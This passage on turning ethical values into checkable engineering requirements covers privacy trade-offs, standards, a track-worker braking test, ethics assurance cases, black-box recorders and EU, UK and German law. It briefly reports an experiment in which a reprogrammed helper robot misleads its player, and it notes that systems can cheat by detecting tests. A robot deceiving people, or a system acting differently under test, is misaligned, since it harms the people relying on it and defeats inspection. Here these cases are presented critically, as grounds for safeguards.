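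The refrigerant that met all the limits still contributed heavily to global warming, and environmental groups opposed it. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant instead. The flammability limit should have excluded this coolant, but the new refrigerator had a low risk of explosion, which is what matters to a family. Explosion risk was therefore a better safety requirement than coolant flammability. A German certification body approved the refrigerator, and other European manufacturers followed.

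Privacy also has more than one specification. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of it, which lead to different designs for the plant:

| Privacy as | What it would require of the plant |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Collect as little location data as possible and delete it soon |
| Control | Let each worker decide who receives her data and for what purpose |
| Contextual integrity | Send data only where it fits the setting, such as to firefighters during a fire |

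Control is the weakest of these definitions of privacy in a workplace, because a worker who needs her job can't easily refuse to share her data. Contextual integrity suits emergencies better. Van de Poel gives the example of medical data, which people will usually share with a doctor but not an employer. The plant that reports a fever to managers fails that standard, but it could send the same warning to a company nurse without losing much safety.

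The engineers could also consider what data the guidance system needs. To work out which door is safest, it needs the positions of 37 people but not their names. Anonymous floor sensors could supply the positions and would be useless for ranking workers by speed. The sensors would be less useful to a worker in a wheelchair, who may need a different route, unless she chose to carry a badge that identified her. That exception seems acceptable, since she would get the benefit.

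*Values in Design and Responsible Innovation* (Taebi, 2021) uses airport body scanners as a case where security, privacy and safety were all at stake. Early scanners showed staff a detailed image of the passenger's naked body, and some exposed passengers to X-rays. Later machines used radio waves, and their software displayed a generic outline with marks where staff should search. This gave passengers more privacy while keeping the search, though the software still has to be good enough at detecting weapons.

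Engineers can redesign a system without deciding how values compare, as long as the new design is at least as good on all of them. Such a design may not exist, or it may cost too much. Redefining a value can also weaken it. For example, a company that redefines privacy as "we told the workers about the cameras" still has the conflict in practice.

These methods assume that everybody agrees on the scores, but people often disagree. Van de Poel separates conflicts between values from conflicts between people, and warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful and neglect everyone else's. At the plant, the most powerful would usually be the managers. He describes a method in which designers leave out features that some people strongly oppose, such as letting supervisors see location records, and include features that most people want, such as lit signs to the safest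 exit. People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons. A security officer may want to delete location records every night so that thieves can't steal them, while a union wants them deleted for its members' sake.

The methods work best in combination. The plant's designers could first reject any design that violates a clear duty, such as one that films in changing rooms or blocks an exit, then look for a better design, and only then use weights to choose among the remaining options. This order limits the damage the weights can do, because even a high total cannot bring back a rejected design.

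### Ethical behaviour depends on security

An ethical robot has to know what people want and what would hurt them, and this knowledge is equally useful to somebody who wants to hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a human player who didn't know the answer. The other robot knew the answer and could predict the player's next choice.

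In the first experiment, the helper pointed out the right choice only when the player was heading for the wrong one. After a very small change to its program, it ignored the player and took the reward for itself. After another small change, it steered the player towards losing, even though it gained nothing.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who builds an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one. They consider requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it can operate, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They still support ethical robots, but think that preventing misuse is beyond engineering and needs regulation and law. Without these, they argue, work on ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse.

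The experiments were simple, and the researchers programmed the player to follow the helper's advice every time. A person would probably stop listening after losing a few rounds, but someone in a fire can't try again after following bad advice. In Trentesaux and Karnouskos's simulated plant, the worst advice killed five times as many workers as the best, and anyone who controlled the plant's choice could use the same simulation to find the worst door. A plain alarm gives no advice for an attacker to reverse.

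This is a serious argument against adding prediction to a machine that doesn't otherwise need it. It has less force for a self-driving car, which has to predict what pedestrians will do anyway. An ethical component therefore adds little that an attacker couldn't already use. Security measures also don't help if the manufacturer or the owner makes the harmful change, which is why Vanderelst and Winfield turn to the law.

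Hamad and Steinhorst argue that a security problem in an autonomous cyber-physical system can immediately become a safety problem, because the machine acts on the physical world and no person is there to step in. They also think that current methods of assessing attacks emphasize safety too much, though they find this understandable. Recent failures in household robots support this second claim, because the main danger was to privacy.

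In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a video game controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, he found he also had access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. DJI told the magazine that it had found the flaw in an internal review in January and fixed it with two automatic updates.

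In July, *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported a similar flaw that exposed the cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords of another maker's vacuums. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a round-up of such cases, reports that the company has since fixed the flaw and that there is no public evidence of criminals using it.

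Larger robots have had worse flaws. In September 2025 security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness that let a nearby attacker take over several of the Chinese company Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed ways to take full control of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, nobody had publicly confirmed a complete fix at the time. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released new software on 1 September, which Laflamme had not checked. The same round-up describes a Spanish government warning about the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. An attacker could steer it, watch through its cameras and stop the operator from regaining control, and the warning listed no fix.

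The round-up also cites a new public database of robot flaws, which a group of robot hackers set up. Only 127 of its 255 robot-specific entries, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. The group itself judged that 81 of the 255 could put people in serious physical danger, but this is not a count of attacks. A database of known flaws can't show how common flaws are among all robots, but the low share of confirmed fixes is worrying for machines that may stay in use for ten years or more.

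None of these robots is known to have had an ethical controller, and researchers or owners found the flaws before any reported harm. But the alarm-only plant could fail in the same way. Its privacy score of 7 depends on the sensors staying off until there is a fire. If an intruder can switch them on unnoticed, or a manager can with an administrator's password, the workers have no more privacy than under constant tracking, which scored 2. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the total for alarm-only tracking falls from 37 to 32, and the best of the three designs becomes the worst. A switch that physically cuts power to the sensors until the fire alarm sounds would protect the workers' privacy better than a software setting. An intruder could still set off a false alarm, but everyone in the building would hear it.

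## Writing, checking and enforcing an ethical requirement

The requirement "The plant respects its workers' privacy" must be made specific before an inspector can check it. A specific version is that the plant's location sensors have no power until the fire alarm sounds, which she can check with a voltmeter. Safety and security engineers start from equally vague aims, and their standards show two ways to make them specific.

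### Levels for safety and security, procedures for ethics

The safety series IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, and the industrial security series IEC 62443 defines four security levels, but the two scales share only their numbering. The failure rates below are for functions that run continuously, such as one that keeps a train under its speed limit.

| Level | Safety: dangerous failures per hour | Security: what the system should withstand |
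|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | Sophisticated attack with large resources and high motivation |

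At safety level 3, a function may fail dangerously at most once in ten million hours. For a railway with 1,000 trains running day and night, that limit allows an average of slightly less than one such failure a year.

The security levels, which come from a 2013 part of IEC 62443, include no rates. Nobody can say how many attacks an hour a plant will face, so engineers describe the attacker and check the plant against a list of controls for that level. The safety levels in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which a committee has long been revising, do include failure rates, but they are also partly about procedure. Engineers can rarely measure the failure rate of software in advance, so the standard recommends design and testing methods for software, with stricter ones at higher levels. Ethics could therefore have a respectable standard without a numerical target.

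The two best-known standards for ethics are both procedures. IEEE 7000, from 2021, became the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 in 2022. The project team first describes how and where people will use the system. Then the team works with the people the system affects to list the values at stake, considering good and bad consequences, duties, and the system's effect on people's character. The team ranks the values, writes "ethical value requirements", and derives ordinary system requirements from those value requirements. For the plant, privacy might lead to the value requirement "Supervisors cannot follow an individual worker's movements", and then to the system requirement "The software deletes each position after sixty seconds unless an alarm is active".

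BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, follows the procedure of safety engineering. Designers look for ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or excessive dependence on the robot. They estimate the risk of each hazard, reduce it and check the result, in some cases by asking users. The guide first appeared in 2016, and the current edition is from 2023.

Neither IEEE 7000 nor BS 8611 sets levels like those used for safety. IEEE 7000 lets each project decide how strict to be, so a company that deletes workers' location data after sixty seconds and one that deletes it after a year could both have followed the standard. BS 8611 gives only guidance. A buyer who orders a braking function at safety level 3 knows roughly what she will get, but if she orders a robot "designed to IEEE 7000", she learns only how the maker reached its decisions. Until there are agreed levels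 for, say, workplace privacy, each project has to write its own criteria.

### A requirement for the people on the track

Standing passengers fall over when a train brakes hard. Suppose a railway therefore programs its driverless trains to brake more gently in an emergency, at 0.9 metres per second squared instead of 1.2. With these invented figures, a train travelling at 80 km/h with a one-second reaction time would stop as follows.

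| Braking | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a worker 250 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (1.2 m/s²) | 228 m | The train has already stopped |
| Gentle (0.9 m/s²) | 297 m | About 33 km/h |

Gentle braking benefits the passengers but puts the track workers at greater risk. A specification could forbid this with the sentence "Measures that protect passengers must not raise the risk to track workers." The underlying value is that nobody should face extra danger purely for other people's benefit.

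Engineers can't test that sentence yet, because it doesn't give them anything to compare the risk with. If they compare the new train with one that a person drives, it might pass because its sensors notice workers sooner than a driver would, and the railway could then spend that gain on its passengers. It is stricter to compare the train with the same train when the measure is switched off. This fits the wording better, since the sentence is about measures and not about whole trains. The full requirement might then look like this:

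| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | With the measure on, the train never hits a worker whom it would have missed with the measure off, and never hits a worker at a higher speed |
| Test | Engineers simulate 30,000 randomly drawn encounters twice, with the measure on and off, and check the simulator against runs with dummies on a closed track |
| Evidence kept | The software version, the encounters and who chose their range, both results for each encounter, recordings of the closed-track runs, and comments from the track workers' representatives |
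| Release blocked if | Any encounter breaks the criterion, real stopping distances exceed simulated ones by more than 5 per cent, the software has changed since the test, or evidence is missing |

Each encounter runs twice under the same conditions, so only the measure can explain a difference. If the measure does harm in a share *p* of encounters, the chance that *n* random encounters reveal no harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If 30,000 encounters reveal no harm, the engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the measure does harm in fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000, provided that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

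Suppose the line has 200 track workers and 50 close encounters a year. The measure would then cause at most one extra collision in 200 years, or a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000 per worker. The rough British limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, so a check against that limit alone could allow an increase forty times as large.

Gentle braking soon fails this test because it violates the criterion in the case of the worker at 250 metres. The engineers could make the train brake gently only when its sensors detect nobody ahead, and brake hard as soon as somebody appears. That design depends on reliable detection. In Koopman's tests, a vision system missed people in high-visibility vests, which track workers wear, so the test encounters have to include workers in these vests, at night, crouching, and half hidden behind equipment.

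Perfect detection wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the train brakes gently for three seconds because of a door fault, and a worker then steps out. Even if the train brakes hard from that moment, it stops about 16 metres further on than if it had braked hard from the start. A worker standing in those 16 metres would be hit because of the gentle braking. The railway can drop gentle braking wherever people may be working, or it can accept a small extra risk and perhaps give the workers armbands that warn them of approaching trains. Accepting that risk is another ethical decision, and the specification should record who agreed to it.

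A project manager with a deadline will look for a waiver of the ethical requirement, so the specification should name one person outside the project who can grant it. It should also require that person to explain the reasons to the track workers.

### Arguing that the whole system is acceptable

A train could pass the track-worker test and still be useless to passengers in wheelchairs. To judge a system as a whole, safety engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a required property in its intended use. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* that the British offshore industry adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. In the usual notation, developed at the University of York in the 1990s, the main claim is at the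 top, narrower claims support it, and evidence supports the narrowest claims.

Menon and Alexander (2017), in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed an "ethics case" to accompany the safety case. Its main claim is that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its proposed context. The developers have to show that they kept to a professional code, since otherwise nobody can rely on their test records. They also have to show that they wrote down the ethics the vehicle should follow, that these fit local laws and norms, and that the design follows them closely enough. No system is perfectly ethical, just as none is perfectly safe, so the developers list the gaps between the vehicle's behaviour and the stated ethics and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable.

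The same paper makes a good argument for holding a machine's developers to a higher standard than a driver. A driver in a collision has only a moment to choose and usually isn't blamed for choosing badly, but an engineer makes the same decision calmly, months in advance, so the public may expect her to get it right.

A later version, by Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, adds a procedure with seven phases:

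1. Examine the developers' own professional ethics.
2. Identify the norms of the place where the vehicle will drive.
3. Write the ethical requirements and turn them into design requirements.
4. Build the vehicle to them.
5. Test it against them.
6. Watch for new behaviour in service.
7. Withdraw the vehicle at the end of its life.

Serious concerns in the first phase can stop the project. The team returns to the third phase if the vehicle fails its tests, and to the second if the vehicle later learns behaviour that breaks the requirements.

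The developers also describe each risk by its size, who is exposed to it, where and when the harm would occur, and what would cause it. This would expose the problem with gentle braking, which moves risk from passengers to track workers. Menon and Alexander think that developers should explain such trade-offs to the public. For example, passengers and pedestrians should both know if a car puts its passengers' safety first.

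Under the procedure, a team whose vehicle fails its tests goes back to writing requirements, and a team that is behind schedule could weaken them to pass the next time. Somebody outside the team should have to approve any relaxation, and the earlier versions should stay on file. Menon and Alexander assume that developers comply with human rights law but don't recommend any particular ethical principles. A company could therefore write a careful ethics case for the fleet that saves five more lives a year by shifting deaths onto cyclists. The method had no worked case study when they published it.

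In PRAISE, a pattern proposed by Porter and colleagues, the use of a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The argument for this rests on four principles from medical ethics (do good, do no unjustified harm, respect human autonomy, and be just), supported by transparency.

Their example is an imagined robo-taxi service. The team lists the groups it affects, from passengers and pedestrians to human taxi drivers and the city council. For each group, the team records the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy in three tables. It then compares the groups and looks for unacceptable combinations:

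- A group bears risk and gets nothing in return.
- A group bears risk, gets very little, and receives no compensation.
- People who bear risk also have their autonomy unduly limited.

If changes to the design or the service can't remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable. The team next checks that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities, for example by making poorer residents travel further to find affordable transport. Finally, the team and the affected groups adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, such as an ethicist, takes part to stop the most powerful groups from dominating.

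The fleet that shifts deaths onto cyclists would struggle to pass this test, because cyclists face more danger and gain perhaps slightly cleaner air. Gentle braking might pass, however, because the pattern is applied to the use of a whole system, and track workers may gain more from the train's better sensors than they lose from its braking. A company that wants the stricter protection still has to write the separate requirement.

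Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is the lack of a settled way to measure non-physical harm, limits on autonomy or the right amount of information. There may also be little data on conditions before the system arrived. They had not yet applied the pattern to a real system, and they leave open who counts as affected, which could include the miners who dig up the minerals for the car's electronics, or future generations.

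The final step is also fragile. A taxi driver who expects to lose his job may reject every version of the plan. His rejection counts only if it is reasonable, so somebody has to decide whether it is. If the ethicist decides and the developer pays her, the driver has grounds to doubt her independence.

### Recording what the machine decided

Tests before release can't explain why a train later stopped in a tunnel. Trentesaux and Karnouskos have their controller log its decisions. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a separate recorder called an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorders that large aircraft have carried since 1958. Charisi and colleagues want it to record the internal states of the machine's ethical governor as well as the machine's sensor data. An investigator could then follow the machine's reasoning in the moments before an accident, work out who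 is accountable, and recommend a correction.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for such a box. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another gives the number of records in the box and the period they cover. The rest contain the robot's sensor readings, its motor commands, what the motors actually did, and the robot's decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the box is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

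A robot could also use the box to answer a user who asks why it did something. The draft notes that this would break the draft's own rule, because the robot would have to read from the box.

The draft makes optional much of what an investigator would need, including the field for the robot's decision and its reason, and all the sensor and motor fields. Apart from housekeeping data such as dates and record sizes, a robot record must contain only the time on the robot's own clock. A maker could therefore fit a box that conforms to the draft but is useless after an accident. This is probably a fault of an early draft, since the paper describes recording all of these data as the purpose of the box. A later version could make the fields compulsory.

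Overwriting is a bigger problem for ethics than for safety. A box with room for 36,000 records that writes ten a second holds one hour. That is enough for a collision, which people notice immediately. But a worker may need months to suspect that a robot always gives her the heaviest loads, and by then the box has overwritten its records thousands of times. A longer memory would help her, but because the box can store pictures and sound, it would also keep more of what her colleagues do and say.

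Each record ends with a checksum, a short number that the box computes from the record's contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental damage. Anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum to match, so the draft needs stronger protection if investigators are to trust a box that the maker has held.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal of such an investigation. Volunteers acted out an accident in which one of them wore a powered upper-body exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the victim and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the data in the box to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A rehearsal is a sensible way to find out what data investigators need, but it can't show whether a company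 would hand over the data after a real injury.

### What the law requires

A company has to follow these standards only if a contract or a law requires it. The five laws below, which do bind companies, differ in how much they cover besides safety and security.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | Ethics beyond safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | Makers, keepers and supervisors of driverless vehicles | Rules on driverless vehicles since July 2021 | Some |
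| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers and distributors of machinery, including industrial robots | From 20 January 2027 | Very little |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Very little |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Bans since February 2025, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Much |
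| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies responsible for self-driving vehicles and services | Full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | Some |

The German act comes closest to regulating the trolley problem. According to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), it allows driverless vehicles in defined areas if a human "technical supervisor" can intervene in an emergency. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) quotes its rules for unavoidable harm. The vehicle's accident-avoidance system must put human life above property and everything else. If every option endangers someone's life, the system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

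An engineer could turn the second rule into a test by changing only the apparent age or sex of the simulated pedestrians and checking that the car's path stays the same. But the act doesn't define personal characteristics, and Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether crossing the road illegally counts as one. They also find no clear answer on whether the car may consider how many people it would hit. They suspect not, given the German constitutional court's rulings on weighing lives against each other, but they want legislators rather than companies to decide. *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars*, a law article on the same act, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas.

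The rule also seems to apply only once harm is unavoidable, so a car that passes slightly closer to cyclists on every trip would probably never trigger it.

The act is stronger on evidence, since it lets the federal motor transport authority request data such as a vehicle's location, speed and alternative manoeuvres, particularly for research into accidents. The text in a paper of the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the German states, also requires the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that its keeper can store the data, and to explain the privacy settings in plain language. The details of approval are in a separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which an act of May 2026 amended.

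The EU Machinery Regulation is a safety law, but it covers autonomy more thoroughly than its predecessor. A machine that learns must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year. The regulation's closest approach to an ethical requirement is that manufacturers must consider the psychological stress that working beside a robot may cause. It doesn't cover cars or trains.

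The Cyber Resilience Act would have applied to the robot vacuums whose cameras strangers could watch. Since September 2026, a maker has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. From December 2027, makers must also fix flaws for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. The act's security requirements also provide some privacy protection, because a product may process only the data it needs. The act doesn't cover cars, which have their own security rules.

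The AI Act goes much further, because it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It already forbids employers to use AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A plant may therefore use AI to detect an operator's fatigue, but not his boredom. AI that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour, or monitors and evaluates their performance, counts as high-risk. Its supplier will have to assess the risks to workers' rights and design the system to allow human oversight and keep automatic logs. The employer will have to tell workers about the system before using it. These duties would cover the plant that ranks workers by speed.

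However, the high-risk duties will not apply to that plant until December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. It also moved the duties for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars and trains. EU lawmakers only have to take them into account when writing new rules for those vehicles, so the driverless train remains largely outside the law that, of the five, deals most with ethics.

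The British act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and consider it when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. Ministers must write the principles with the aim of making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The fleet that saves 30 lives a year but kills ten more cyclists than human drivers do could meet both aims. The aims also allow ministers to add a principle about who bears the risk, which would do more for cyclists than the German rule on dilemmas.

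Other parts of the British act are ethical in a plainer sense. The act restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself. Authorities that license automated passenger services must consider whether a service will help them learn how to serve older and disabled people. Under the act, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, which reduces the risk that she takes the blame for the manufacturer's mistake. Official inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without trying to establish blame.

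The five laws would require a company to do a good deal about workers' rights but almost nothing about risk transfer. No law in the table would stop the railway from protecting its passengers at the expense of its track workers, as long as the workers' risk stayed tolerable under ordinary safety law.

### Whether it all becomes box-ticking

Sceptics expect companies to fill in ethical forms and change nothing. Porter and colleagues discuss Munn's criticism that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They answer that their pattern defines its terms, has a place for arguing about trade-offs, and may gain force as regulators adopt such frameworks. They add that nobody should use it as a checklist, but a company in a hurry can ignore that advice.

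The history of safety cases supports the sceptics. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Experienced companies had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as paperwork. Dignity is harder to assess than fuel pipes and hot air ducts, so a case claiming that a system respects it can certainly fail in the same way.

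Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and more useful to the people who operate the aircraft, not abolished. Checklists can also help. A question about whether anyone tested the train's doors with a wheelchair is dull, but it will sometimes remind a team that forgot.

Box-ticking is easiest when no evidence could ever count against a requirement, as with "The system respects human dignity". The train's requirement can fail, because one bad encounter out of 30,000 is enough to block the train. The railway could still cheat by leaving difficult encounters out of the simulation, much as Volkswagen's cars fully controlled their emissions only when their software detected a test. An outside inspector can make this harder by selecting some of the encounters herself and keeping them secret until the day of the test.

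Porter and colleagues suggest signs that their framework is working, and the same signs could be used for any ethical requirement. One is that people find problems they would otherwise have missed. Another is that the process leads to concrete changes that treat the affected groups more fairly. A regulator could ask a company for a list of such changes. A short list might mean that the company designs its machines well from the start. But if its ethical requirements have never delayed a release or altered a design in ten years, the regulator should probably look at how the company writes those requirements.
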